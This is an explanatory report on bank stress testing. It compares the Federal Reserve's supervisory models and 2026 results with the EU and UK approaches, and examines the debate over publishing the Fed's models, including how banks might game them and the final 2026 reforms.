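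When the formula gives a buffer above the 2.5% minimum, each extra dollar of loss projected through the quarter when the capital ratio is lowest adds a dollar to required capital. The projection has no effect when the formula gives less than 2.5%, because the minimum applies instead. If the same bank's ratio fell by only one point, the formula would give 1.4%, but the buffer would still be 2.5% and the requirement 7.0%.

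### Independence and conservatism

The Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) sets out the principles behind the models. One principle is independence, which means that the models use data from the banks but avoid the banks' own models and estimates as far as possible. The same model applies to every bank, so two banks with identical portfolios get identical projected losses. To support this approach, the Federal Reserve cites evidence, including work by Firestone and Rezende, that banks' models give materially different losses for the same assets.

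The Federal Reserve's estimates of trading losses depend on sensitivities that the banks calculate with their own models. The Federal Reserve generally tries to avoid terms specific to each bank, but its revenue models include them because it found that a bank's own history predicts its revenue better than industry data do. Banks can also ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider a result. After Morgan Stanley asked in 2025, the Federal Reserve agreed to recalculate the bank's buffer and made matching changes to two models for the 2026 test. One change stopped the test from treating highly rated governments as the trading partner that defaults.

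Conservatism means choosing, among reasonable assumptions, the one that produces larger losses or lower revenue. If a bank's data are too poor to show how risky a portfolio is, the Federal Reserve applies a high loss rate, which gives the bank a reason to report properly. Some banks objected to the assumption that they keep lending through a recession, since banks tend to shrink in recessions. The Federal Reserve kept the assumption because the test is supposed to show whether banks could keep lending.

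A separate team inside the Federal Reserve checks the models each year, and outside academics advise on those checks. When a change in method would move any bank's CET1 ratio by half a percentage point or more, the Federal Reserve averages the results of the old and new models in the first year.

Large banks also run stress tests with their own models. Supervisors use these tests to judge how well a bank understands its risks and plans its capital, but the projected losses do not enter the buffer formula. The bank directly chooses only one figure in that formula, its planned dividends. During the consultation on the policy statement, one respondent proposed using the banks' models to assess their capital, and another wanted private discussions whenever a bank's result differed from the supervisor's. The Federal Reserve rejected both proposals. It did not want one bank to learn something about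 the test that the others and the public did not know.

### The 2026 results

In June 2026, the Federal Reserve reported that all 32 banks in the test would stay above their minimum capital requirements. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% by the fourth quarter of the scenario and rose back to 12.7% by the ninth. Most of the fall came in the first quarter, when the ratio dropped to 11.5%. Trading and counterparty losses accounted for about 0.3 percentage points of that drop.

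The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) breaks down the total over nine quarters.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue after expenses and operational losses | 719 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −635 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37 |
| Losses on securities and other items | −46 |
| Income before tax | 1 |

Headlines about the test usually give the total projected loss, which was $708 billion this year. Projected revenue covered all of it, even after $211 billion of operational losses. If projected revenue had been a tenth lower, the banks would have ended the nine quarters with $72 billion less before tax, or about 0.6% of their RWA. The revenue models therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the loss models, although they get less attention.

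In the scenario, credit cards produced the largest loan losses, at $203 billion or 17.1% of balances. Corporate loans lost 9.0%, commercial property loans 8.8% and ordinary mortgages 1.5%. Synchrony, a card lender, lost 20.7% of its loans, but its CET1 ratio fell by only 0.1 points because card interest brings in so much revenue. The largest fall was 8.2 points at Deutsche Bank's US business, which started with a ratio of 22.6%. The lowest ratio any bank reached was 6.7%, at First Citizens, against a minimum of 4.5%.

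At 19 of the 32 banks, the ratio fell by less than 2.5 points or rose. Before dividends are counted, those banks would all get the minimum buffer, regardless of the exact change in the ratio. The 2026 results will not change any bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve voted in February to leave existing buffers in place until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with revised models.

### How accurate the projections are

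Backtesting compares a prediction with an outcome, but the scenario never happens exactly as written. The pandemic came closest. In April 2020 the US unemployment rate reached almost 15%, compared with 10% in the test. Yet the combined capital ratio of the banks in the Federal Reserve data fell only from 11.9% at the end of 2019 to 11.5% in the next quarter, then rose to 12.7% by the end of 2020. The small drop does not prove that the models exaggerate losses, because the government sent large sums to households and businesses, which kept many borrowers from defaulting, and the Federal Reserve restricted dividends and share buybacks.

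Year-to-year changes in the results provide some indirect evidence. Banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. One percentage point is worth about $126 billion of capital at today's RWA. According to Reg Report's *Fed's 2025 Stress Test Shows Banks Well Positioned to Withstand Severe Recession* (2025), the Federal Reserve attributed part of the small decline in 2025 to unintended volatility in its models. The Federal Reserve (2025) also pointed to strong recent profits, which raised projected revenue, and to unusual trading positions that some banks held on the day it measured them.

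Recent profits mattered again in 2026. Higher loan losses and smaller gains on bonds would have made the fall 0.4 points larger than the year before, but higher projected interest income reduced it by 0.5. The comparison is imperfect because ten more banks took part in 2026. Still, the models projected a smaller fall even though share and commercial property prices dropped further in the scenario, largely because banks had recently earned more and interest rates in the scenario stayed higher. It is uncertain whether banks could keep that income in a severe recession.

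A model can also be accurate for its scenario but fail to predict what happens. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. The bank was not yet due to take the stress test, but the scenarios at the time assumed falling rates, so the test would have projected gains on those bonds. Rates also fall in the 2026 scenario, and the resulting gains on bonds and similar items add $43 billion to the banks' capital.

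Outsiders have had little chance to test the Federal Reserve's models. The economist Paul Kupiec has studied simple stress models that use a few totals for each bank, such as its total construction loans. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, points out that the Federal Reserve's models are very different because they use details of individual loans. It adds that too little was public for anyone to work out how sensitive those models are to their assumptions. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to disclose much more about its models, so better outside tests may follow.

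### Whether the results tell investors anything new

If the supervisor only repeated what investors already knew, share prices would barely move when it published the results. Averaging the price moves across banks can understate the reaction, because good news for one bank and bad news for another cancel out. If one bank's share price ends up 3% above what the market's movement would predict and another's ends up 3% below, the average abnormal return is zero, even though investors learned something about both banks.

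Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the information in the federal reserve stress tests*, measured the size of abnormal returns regardless of direction. They found that these returns were significantly larger than usual, and trading unusually heavy, when the Federal Reserve disclosed results. The effect seemed stronger for banks that were riskier or had more debt. Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller concluded in a 2016 post on the New York Fed's blog that the disclosures were still providing new information several years after they began.

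Flannery and colleagues found no evidence to support the worry that analysts would stop doing their own research and wait for the official results.

These studies show that investors learned something, but not what. In the years they cover, the Federal Reserve also used the test to decide whether banks could pay their planned dividends, so investors may have been reacting partly to news about payouts rather than to new information about the loans. The stronger reaction at riskier banks fits both explanations, since those banks also had the most reason to worry that the Federal Reserve would block their dividends.

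## Stress tests that European and British banks run themselves

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the agency that develops common standards for bank supervision in the European Union, coordinates the EU's stress test every two years. Each bank projects its own losses, and supervisors then challenge its figures. Because the bank gains most from a low estimate, the authorities limit its choices beforehand and compare its figures with their own estimates afterwards.

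The latest completed round, the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025), covered 64 banks with about 75% of EU banking assets. Of these, 51 were in the euro area. The ECB tested another 45 euro area banks under the same scenario with a slightly simpler method, bringing the euro area total to 96.

### What the bank may decide

Every bank faces the same scenario. The 2025 scenario covers three years and begins with worsening geopolitical and trade conflicts. EU GDP falls by 6.3% and unemployment rises by 5.8 percentage points. Higher energy prices push up inflation and market interest rates, whereas rates fall in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario.

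The bank uses its own models to turn the scenario into credit, market and operational losses, but the EBA's method rules out some convenient assumptions. The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) explains that a bank must keep its balance sheet unchanged, so it cannot assume it would sell its worst loans in time. Its projected RWA cannot fall below their starting level, and it must apply a standard tax rate of 30%.

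Banks also no longer project most of their own income. The authorities took over projecting fee income in the 2023 test and most net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid) in the 2025 test. These changes did not make the result harsher. Revenue after administrative costs added 4.8 percentage points to the CET1 ratio over the three years of the 2025 scenario, up from 3.5 points in the 2023 test, because banks had become more profitable. Higher recent profits had the same effect in the US test.

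### Three rounds of challenge

Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking*, describe how the ECB reviews the projections that euro area banks submit. The ECB first checks that a bank has followed the EBA's rules. It then compares the bank's figures with those of other banks and with the results of its own "challenger" models, which it runs on supervisory data. If the gap is material, the ECB flags it and the bank must "comply or explain", which means adopting the ECB's view or producing evidence for its own.

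Suppose a bank projects that 3% of its loans to manufacturers will default in the first year, while the ECB's model gives 5%. The bank might reply that most of these borrowers make medicines, for which demand holds up in recessions, and send their default records as evidence. If the records are convincing, the bank can keep its 3%. The process has three cycles over several months, and if the bank has not made its case by the last one, the ECB asks it to use the ECB's figure.

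In 2025 the banks' first submissions implied that their combined CET1 ratio would fall by 3.08 percentage points. The ECB's checks raised the projected fall to 3.96 points, an increase of 29%. One point of the ratio equals about €90 billion of capital for these banks, so the difference is nearly €80 billion.

That is a net figure, and it is not a clean measure of bias. Some of the corrections may have fixed data errors, and the ECB's models can also be wrong. A bank that expects the supervisor to raise its loss estimates may also start by submitting estimates lower than it believes. But the correction went in the same direction as the ECB's earlier review of the models that banks use for their capital requirements.

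In *Why prudent projections are the backbone of sound stress testing* (2025), de Guindos and Elderson, two senior ECB officials, wrote that some banks had submitted overly optimistic projections in earlier rounds. They announced that banks would have to submit their credit risk data before receiving the ECB's benchmarks, since a bank that sees the benchmarks first knows where the ECB will challenge its figures. They added that banks with overly optimistic projections could expect visits during the test and inspections after it. The ECB did visit selected banks in 2025. In its press release on the results (ECB, 2025), it judged the submissions generally adequate, although its checks still added those 0.88 points.

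### From the result to a bank's capital

After the corrections, the 96 banks' projected losses were €628 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio fell from 16.0% to 12.0%. Capital at 24 of them would have fallen far enough in at least one year to restrict dividends, and four would have breached a binding capital or leverage requirement. The ratio fell by 5.0 points in the previous round. The ECB attributes the smaller fall this time mainly to higher profits, though new capital rules make the two rounds hard to compare exactly.

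No bank passes or fails. The ECB uses the result to set Pillar 2 guidance, the amount of CET1 it expects a bank to hold on top of its binding requirements. It does this in two steps:

1. It places the bank in one of several buckets according to the largest fall in its CET1 ratio during the scenario. Each bucket has a range of guidance, and the ranges of neighboring buckets overlap.
2. The team that supervises the bank picks a figure, normally within that range. It can take account of changes since the test began, such as the sale of a risky business.

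This link is looser than the US formula for the stress capital buffer. A European bank that slightly lowers its projected losses may stay in the same bucket, and its supervisors can offset any gain if they distrust the projection. The guidance is also not binding, so a bank that falls below it faces no automatic limits on dividends. But poor data or weak modelling in the test can contribute to a higher binding requirement.

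The guidance eased after the 2025 round, but overall CET1 requirements and guidance for 2026 stayed at 11.2% of risk-weighted assets, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe's Banks Face 'Unprecedentedly High' Risk of Shocks, ECB Warns* (2025).

Between rounds the ECB runs narrower exercises. In 2026 it asked 110 banks to design a geopolitical crisis that would cut their CET1 ratio by three percentage points (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*, 2026). Because the ECB sets the loss, a bank cannot understate it, but the bank can still make itself look safe by claiming that only a very extreme crisis would cause a loss that large.

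### The Bank of England's mix

The supervisor's models affect the result more directly in the UK test. *Stress testing the UK banking system* explains that the results draw on both the Bank of England's own models and those of the participating banks. The 2025 test covered Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, Santander UK, Standard Chartered and Nationwide, which together provide 75% of lending to the UK economy. None had to strengthen its capital as a result, according to MLex's *UK's largest banks found resilient to shocks in latest stress test* (2025).

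In 2024 the Bank decided to combine full tests, in which banks take part, with "desktop" tests, which it runs on its own models. It planned to hold a full test every other year. It published the results of the last one in December 2025, so the next would fall in 2027, the same year as the next EU-wide test. Desktop tests let the Bank monitor banks between full tests without asking seven of them to build new projections.

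### Whether banks fit their models to the test

A bank that runs its own stress test can change its model after seeing the scenario. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for signs of this in the EU-wide tests of 2014 and 2016. They could not see the banks' models, but the EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan, year and scenario. From these they estimated how strongly each bank's losses reacted to GDP growth, unemployment and inflation in each test. They could then apply a bank's estimated 2014 model to the 2016 scenario, and vice versa.

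Suppose a bank's 2014 model gives a loss of 20 in the 2014 scenario and 24 in the 2016 scenario, and its 2016 model gives 21 in the 2016 scenario. If its loans have not changed, the new scenario raises the loss by 4 and the new model lowers it by 3. Across 50 observations, Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario were also those whose new models reduced losses the most. The changes were larger at banks that relied more on internal models for their capital requirements.

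If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 test would have been higher, on average, by 1.7% of their CET1 capital. That is small, but the average for the ten banks that gained most was 15%. For the hypothetical bank with capital of 60 and RWA of 500, 15% of capital is 9, or 1.8 percentage points of its capital ratio.

The correlation by itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario effect and the model effect both depend on the same estimate, the loss that the 2014 model would have given in the 2016 scenario. An error in that estimate moves the two effects in opposite directions, so errors alone could produce some of the correlation. If the true figure in the example were 22 rather than 24, the scenario would add only 2 and the new model would take away only 1.

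Two other findings support the suspicion more strongly. Each year's models gave lower total losses for that year's scenario and loans than the other year's models did. If the models had simply become more lenient, the later models would have given lower losses for both years. Investors also reacted as if the lower projected losses did not mean safer loans. Banks whose model changes had cut projected losses most saw larger rises in both their share price and the cost of insuring their debt against default. A lower capital requirement benefits shareholders but leaves creditors with less protection.

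Better modelling could still account for part of the change. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the models predicted actual loan losses about as well in 2016 as in 2014, or slightly better, and that banks whose 2014 models had been the most optimistic tended to raise their projections. *Back-testing European stress tests* (2017), which supplied the method for their study, fed the economic conditions that followed the 2014 test into the models implied by that test and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. It found no sign that the test favored banks of a particular size or type of ownership, but this does not show whether individual banks revise their models to suit the next scenario.

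Kok and colleagues repeated the analysis with confidential data on 85 banks and found the same pattern. The results largely held when they used the banks' original submissions, before any corrections. The pattern therefore existed before the ECB's checks, and it remained in the published results after them. Kok and colleagues caution that the method ignores each bank's starting default rates, which affect its losses in the following years.

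A bank also has a choice of models, because several equations linking defaults to the economy may fit the past about equally well but give different results for a deep recession. *A false sense of security in applying handpicked equations*, an ECB working paper, used data on 108 banks to compare equations chosen by hand with an average over many candidates. It warns that a handpicked equation can meet the usual statistical standards and still badly understate how defaults respond to stress. A supervisor who checked only whether each equation met those standards would miss this problem, which is a good reason to compare the bank's results with those of a separate model.

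Some errors become apparent only later. The EBA compared banks' actual losses from misconduct, such as fines and compensation, in 2023 and 2024 with the losses they had projected in the mild baseline scenario of 2023. The banks tended to underestimate losses in the second year. This comparison is possible because the baseline, unlike the adverse scenario, is a forecast.

### Whether scrutiny changes behavior

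Kok and colleagues also asked whether the test affects the risks that banks take. They compared 63 banks in the 2016 test with 69 smaller banks outside it, over the year before the test and the year after. The tested banks cut their average risk weight by 4.2 percentage points relative to the other group. A lower risk weight could mean more generous modelling, but the result also held for loans on the standardized approach. The cut seemed larger at banks that had received closer scrutiny.

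The supervisors did not choose the tested banks at random, and most were larger than the untested ones. The result held when the comparison was limited to more similar banks, but other pressures on large banks could explain part of it. The link with scrutiny is even less certain, because the banks that received the most flags may have been those with the most risk to reduce.

### How the two systems settle a disagreement

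| | EU-wide test | Federal Reserve test |
|---|---|---|
| Who projects loan losses | The bank | The Federal Reserve |
| Who projects most income | The authorities | The Federal Reserve |
| What happens if the bank disagrees | It must justify its figure or adopt the supervisor's | The supervisor's figure stands unless the Federal Reserve agrees to reconsider |
| Effect on capital | Guidance, set with some judgment | A binding buffer, set by formula |

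The European method takes more work. Each bank must build a full set of projections, and the ECB must examine 96 sets while also maintaining its own models. The 2025 test began on 20 January and the results came out on 1 August. For the 2027 round, the EBA (2026) proposes to cut the number of data points it requests by 55%, mainly by using reports that banks already file. The proposal would keep the banks' own loss models and the central projections of income.

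In return, as with internal models for capital requirements, the supervisor can draw on what a bank knows about its own borrowers, and the bank has a reason to improve its risk management. De Guindos (2025), in *Stress testing at the ECB*, accepts that supervisors' models may lose some precision, but points out that they give banks less room for tactical behavior. Supervisors can also use their models to estimate effects that no single bank can. When the ECB let all banks cut lending in the 2025 scenario, its model projected that the credit squeeze would reduce GDP by about 2 more percentage points after three years.

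The Federal Reserve's test is more independent of the banks, but supervisors have interests too. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Bird and colleagues, which found that the Federal Reserve appeared to tilt its published results in favor of large banks and against poorly capitalized ones. Publishing each bank's own estimate as well could help to expose such a bias. In the EU-wide test, outsiders see only each bank's final figures, after any corrections. Investors cannot tell from the ECB's total of 0.88 points which banks began with the most optimistic projections, or which persuaded the supervisor to change its mind.

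## Publishing the supervisor's models and how banks could game them

For years the Federal Reserve published the main variables in its stress-test models but not the full equations. A bank that thought its projected losses were too high could not look for the mistake, and neither could anyone else outside the Federal Reserve. Publishing the equations lets outsiders check for mistakes, but it also lets banks run the models themselves and search for risky assets that the models treat as safe.

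### The banks' complaint

On 24 December 2024, several trade associations, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Federal Reserve over its stress test. Since 2020 the test has set a binding requirement, the stress capital buffer, and US agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The associations argued that the test's scenarios should go through this process too, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, and made a similar case about the models. The day before the lawsuit, the Federal Reserve had announced that it would open both the scenarios and the models to comment, citing recent changes in administrative law. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reported that the two sides later asked the court to pause the case while the Federal Reserve prepared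 to do so.

Banks also complained about how much their buffers moved. Goldman Sachs had a buffer of 5.5% of RWA from October 2023, 6.2% from October 2024 and 3.4% from October 2025. The Federal Reserve first set the 2024 buffer at 6.4%, then lowered it after Goldman asked it to reconsider how the test treated some past expenses. Morgan Stanley also obtained a correction in 2025. A bank that cannot predict its requirement to within a percentage point or two has to hold spare capital against surprises in the test as well as against losses on its loans.

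A buffer should move when a bank's risks change, so these swings do not show that the models were bad. But a bank could not tell how much of a swing came from its own loans and how much from noise in the model. The Federal Reserve itself blamed part of the 2025 change in results on unintended volatility.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was its vice chair for supervision until early 2025, thinks the complaint about secrecy is overstated. Barr (2025) pointed out in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that banks already received an annual description of the models and that the Federal Reserve phased in material changes over two years. In his view, publishing the models in full would amount to "handing out the questions to the test in advance".

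### What the Federal Reserve proposed to publish

The Federal Reserve released the models anyway in October 2025. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) covers all 21 component models. The accompanying documents give the equations, variables and coefficients, explain why the staff chose each method, and discuss the alternatives they rejected.

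Under the proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish this documentation every year and invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to a model. It would have to answer substantive comments on a model change before using the new version. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025) puts the threshold for a material change at a low level, a change of 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) in a single bank's projected capital ratio or 10 basis points for the average bank.

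Publishing scenarios in draft gives banks time to rearrange their holdings before the test measures them. To prevent this, the Federal Reserve proposed to measure balance sheets on 30 September, before it releases the draft scenarios, instead of on 31 December. The results would then use data three months older. The earlier date also would not stop banks from gaming the models, which change slowly and which banks can study all year.

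The Federal Reserve expected publication to help academics and analysts find errors, investors judge banks better, and banks work out how much capital a new line of business would require before entering it. The Federal Reserve also acknowledged that banks would find it easier to minimize their requirements, but concluded that the benefits justified the drawbacks. As Barr (2025) objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, however, it did not try to estimate how much gaming would reduce capital. He also complained that the Federal Reserve had published the models before asking for comments on whether it should. It could not have taken the details back if the comments had persuaded it that publication was a mistake.

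### How a bank games a model it can see

Suppose the published model projects a 4% loss in a recession on two kinds of corporate loan. The bank's own analysts expect 3% on the first kind and 7% on the second, which also pays more interest. If the bank moves 100 from the first to the second, its projected loss stays at 4 and its buffer does not change, but the loss its analysts expect in a recession rises from 3 to 7. The bank has used information about its borrowers that the model leaves out, without misreporting anything.

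Barr expects banks to make this kind of shift. They could do some of this before, because the Federal Reserve published average loss rates for broad groups of loans. With the full equations, a bank can calculate the loss on any individual loan and find much finer differences.

The clearest case of gaming that Barr describes did not depend on a published model. In the late 2010s, some banks began buying "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

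A hypothetical contract shows why this was attractive. It costs $3 million, covers $1 billion of shares for six months and pays for any fall beyond 40%. In the 2026 scenario shares fall by 58%, so the contract would pay 18% of $1 billion, or $180 million. If the test gives the bank full credit for it, the bank's projected losses fall by $177 million after subtracting the contract's price. In a real recession, share prices might take a year or more to fall that far, and the contract would expire before then. Once prices had started to slide, a new one would cost many times as much. Barr objected to the real hedges for the same reason. Banks could not have afforded to keep renewing them in an actual downturn, so they offered little protection.

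Supervisors eventually dealt with the macro hedges. The episode is good evidence that banks will spend money to improve their test results without becoming safer. It is weaker evidence against publishing the models, because a bank didn't need to know the models to use these hedges, only to guess that the next scenario would again be a severe recession.

Banks can also make themselves look safer for a short time. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter the test measured, then reversed the increase. The Federal Reserve cites this work in its proposal and accepts that publishing the models could strengthen the incentive to cut back temporarily on assets for which the models project high losses.

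### Everyone using the same model

If every large bank can see which assets the test projects low losses on, they may all buy those assets. An error in the supervisor's model would then affect the whole banking system at once. When each bank uses its own model, the errors differ from bank to bank, even if they tend to favor the banks.

Barr calls this a "model monoculture", and he also worries about its effect on the banks' risk managers. The largest banks the Federal Reserve supervises must still run their own stress tests. But if the supervisor's model sets the requirement and a bank can reproduce it exactly, the bank has less reason to fund a separate estimate of its risks, or to act on one that is more pessimistic. The Federal Reserve's proposal contains much the same warning, but adds that some convergence would be welcome where a bank copies a feature of the supervisor's model because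 that feature measures risk better.

A bank that can predict its requirement also needs less spare capital above it. Banks see this as a benefit because they can lend against the capital they release. Barr considers it a drawback because the same capital would have absorbed losses in a crisis, whatever the bank's reason for holding it.

### When hiding the model works

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, analyzes whether supervisors should publish their models. In their theory, publishing the model leads to gaming, while hiding it can deter banks from investments that would benefit society. A small example with made-up numbers shows both effects.

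Suppose a bank is deciding whether to buy a new type of loan. The bank knows whether the loans are sound, but the regulator does not. The regulator has only a rough model, which is equally likely to be lenient or strict about this type of loan. If the bank buys the loans and passes the test, it gains 6 on sound loans and 2 on unsound ones, because other people bear part of the losses on the unsound ones. If it buys the loans and fails, it loses 4 whether they are sound or not. If it does not buy, it gains nothing.

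| Regulator's model | Sound loans | Unsound loans |
|---|---|---|
| Published and lenient | Buys, gains 6 | Buys, gains 2 |
| Published and strict | Does not buy | Does not buy |
| Secret | Buys, expects ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1 | Does not buy, would expect ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1 |

A bank that knows the regulator's model chooses loans based only on the model, regardless of what it privately knows about them. Keeping the model secret helps the regulator because the bank then uses its private knowledge and risks failing the test only for loans that are worth the risk.

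If failing costs the bank 8 instead of 4, even sound loans have an expected value of ½ × 6 − ½ × 8 = −1 under a secret model, so the bank stops making them. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If 70% of banks pass, sound loans are worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8 to the bank, and unsound loans are still worth −1.

Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure can still be best, for example when banks have a large appetite for risk. In the original example, suppose the bank gains 5 on unsound loans instead of 2. Under a secret model it expects to gain ½ × 5 − ½ × 4 = 0.5, so it buys them anyway and often fails the test. Secrecy no longer leads the bank to buy only good loans, whereas publishing a strict model would at least have stopped it from buying the bad ones.

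The Federal Reserve's test differs from this example in two ways. Since 2020 a harsh result has usually meant a larger buffer, not a failed test, so banks have less to fear from an uncertain result than in the theory. The Fed also runs the test every year and publishes each bank's results, which lets banks learn about a secret model over time. Even so, secrecy makes it harder for a bank to pick out the loans whose risk the model underestimates.

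### Comments that push in one direction

Some public comments will probably make the models more accurate, but Barr worries about who comments. Suppose ten assumptions each contain an error. Five of them each overstate losses by 2 and the other five each understate losses by 2, so the total is correct. Banks submit good evidence against the five that overstate losses and don't mention the others. The Federal Reserve rightly corrects those five, and the total projected loss is now 10 too low.

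He calls this a one-way ratchet. Others may comment too, but an academic who finds that a model understates losses on credit lines gains little from telling the Federal Reserve, while a bank that finds the opposite may save hundreds of millions of dollars in capital. The first round of scenario comments brought little pressure in either direction. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments* reports only five on the proposed 2026 scenarios. The banks put more effort into commenting on the models. In their joint letter, SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, and other associations asked for bank-specific disclosures and a review of the overall level of capital requirements.

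Staff could counter the ratchet by searching, before each round of comments, for errors that favor the banks. But they would have to publish each material correction and answer the banks' objections to it in writing, within a year. Barr doubts that the Federal Reserve has enough staff for the annual cycle even without such a search.

This also slows down changes that have nothing to do with the banks' complaints. If banks start making a new kind of loan in the spring, the staff may need to draft a model change, publish it and consider the comments before the test can treat the loan properly. The Federal Reserve decided to leave existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public feedback on the models. Barr dissented in February 2026 because those buffers no longer reflected the banks' latest risks, and argued that the delays had already begun (*Statements on Stress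 Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026).

The freeze did give banks less reason to adjust their balance sheets for the test, since the results would not change their buffers. The Federal Reserve had published the draft 2026 scenarios in October 2025, more than two months before the date it used to measure most of the banks' holdings. Governor Lisa Cook acknowledged that this could encourage such adjustments but said the freeze reduced the risk, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

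### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had already tried setting capital with a published stress-test model. The companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages. In 1992 Congress told their new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to base their capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took until 2001 to finish the rule, which set out the model's equations and coefficients in full.

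The test covered ten years and assumed that mortgages across the country would perform as badly as those made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, where a slump in the oil industry had caused many defaults. It also assumed interest rates would rise or fall by up to six percentage points. OFHEO then added 30% to the result to cover management and operational failures.

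At the end of 2007, when house prices were already falling, the test required the two companies to hold about $39 billion of capital between them, and they had about $90 billion. A much cruder rule was stricter, requiring 2.5% of their assets plus 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for other investors, or about $58 billion. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion, although the companies later paid it more than that in dividends.

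Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found two main causes of the failure. OFHEO never updated the model's equations, even as the mortgage market changed, and its scenario for house prices was not severe enough. The equations included the size of a loan relative to the value of the house but not the borrower's credit score, so the model gave a borrower with a history of missed payments the same chance of default as one with a clean record if their loans were otherwise alike.

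Barr uses the case to argue against publication, and the Federal Reserve cites the same paper in its own proposal for its example of an outdated model. But publication was only part of the problem. A secret model would have become outdated too if nobody had re-estimated it, and Congress had written much of the scenario into law. The formal rule also made every change to a coefficient slow and open to dispute. The Federal Reserve can change its scenarios each year and plans to review its models annually, so it can more easily avoid the same mistake. Whether it does depends on how hard the comment process makes it to raise a loss estimate.

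### A change worth $115 billion

The Federal Reserve's October 2025 proposal would also change the models. The new mortgage model would no longer let losses vary by region, so it would leave out some of the damage when house prices collapse in particular places. The corporate loan model would use a less conservative method to estimate the probability of default. Projected operational losses would no longer be higher in scenarios with a worse economy. The test would also assume that banks could adjust some trading positions sooner, leaving less time for losses to build up.

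Barr calculated that the revised credit, market and operational risk models would together have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital. For the example bank with RWA of 500, one percentage point is 5 of capital, compared with the 14 it lost in the earlier hypothetical test.

The Federal Reserve answered that changes to the revenue models would largely offset this. The new models would project less revenue in a recession, so the overall effect on capital requirements would be small. Barr accepted that the offset appeared in the calculations but doubted that it would last. The revenue model would rely on banking industry estimates of expenses and of noninterest income, such as fees. Banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic, and revenue projections would then gradually rise.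 The European authorities, by contrast, stopped letting banks project most of their own income.

Judging by two past tests, the package was roughly neutral. As Barr says, this is weak evidence for a permanent change, because both tests used similar recessions. His own $115 billion figure is also limited, because it measures only one side of the package, not how much total capital requirements would fall.

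The Federal Reserve delayed most of the changes but made a few for 2026. According to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), for corporate loans that banks value at market prices, it now assumes a constant loss given default of 50% and that a failing borrower draws 65% of an unused credit line, both lower than before. Barr dissented here too, arguing that the Federal Reserve was adopting changes that made the test milder without those needed to keep it realistic. Campbell reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026) that the banks' combined capital ratio fell less in the June stress test than in any since the 2020 reform. Higher bank income explains much of that, so the smaller fall doesn't measure the effect of the model changes.

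### The final rules

The Federal Reserve's board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Barr voted against them. According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the final rules closely follow the proposals. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material model changes. From 2028, a bank tested in consecutive years will have a buffer based on the average of its last two results. The later start means both results will come from models the public has had a chance to comment on.

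The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to cut the year-to-year volatility of requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging two years' results can have a similar effect. If a bank's results over four years are 3%, 3%, 5% and 3%, its buffer without averaging rises two points and then falls two. With averaging, it rises from 3% to 4%, stays there for a year and returns to 3%, so the largest move is one point instead of two.

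The new rule averages the results whether the 5% was a fluke or the bank really had become riskier. If it was a fluke, averaging spared the bank an unnecessary swing, but otherwise the bank's buffer rose by only half as much as it should have in the first year. Barr had objected to averaging for this reason when the Federal Reserve first proposed it.

Another provision makes gaming harder because banks with large trading books will face two market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count. A hedge that pays out in only one of the shocks will save the bank little. Public comments may also improve the rules in other ways. Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, highlighted two provisions in the final framework that came from them, as Campbell reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (2026).

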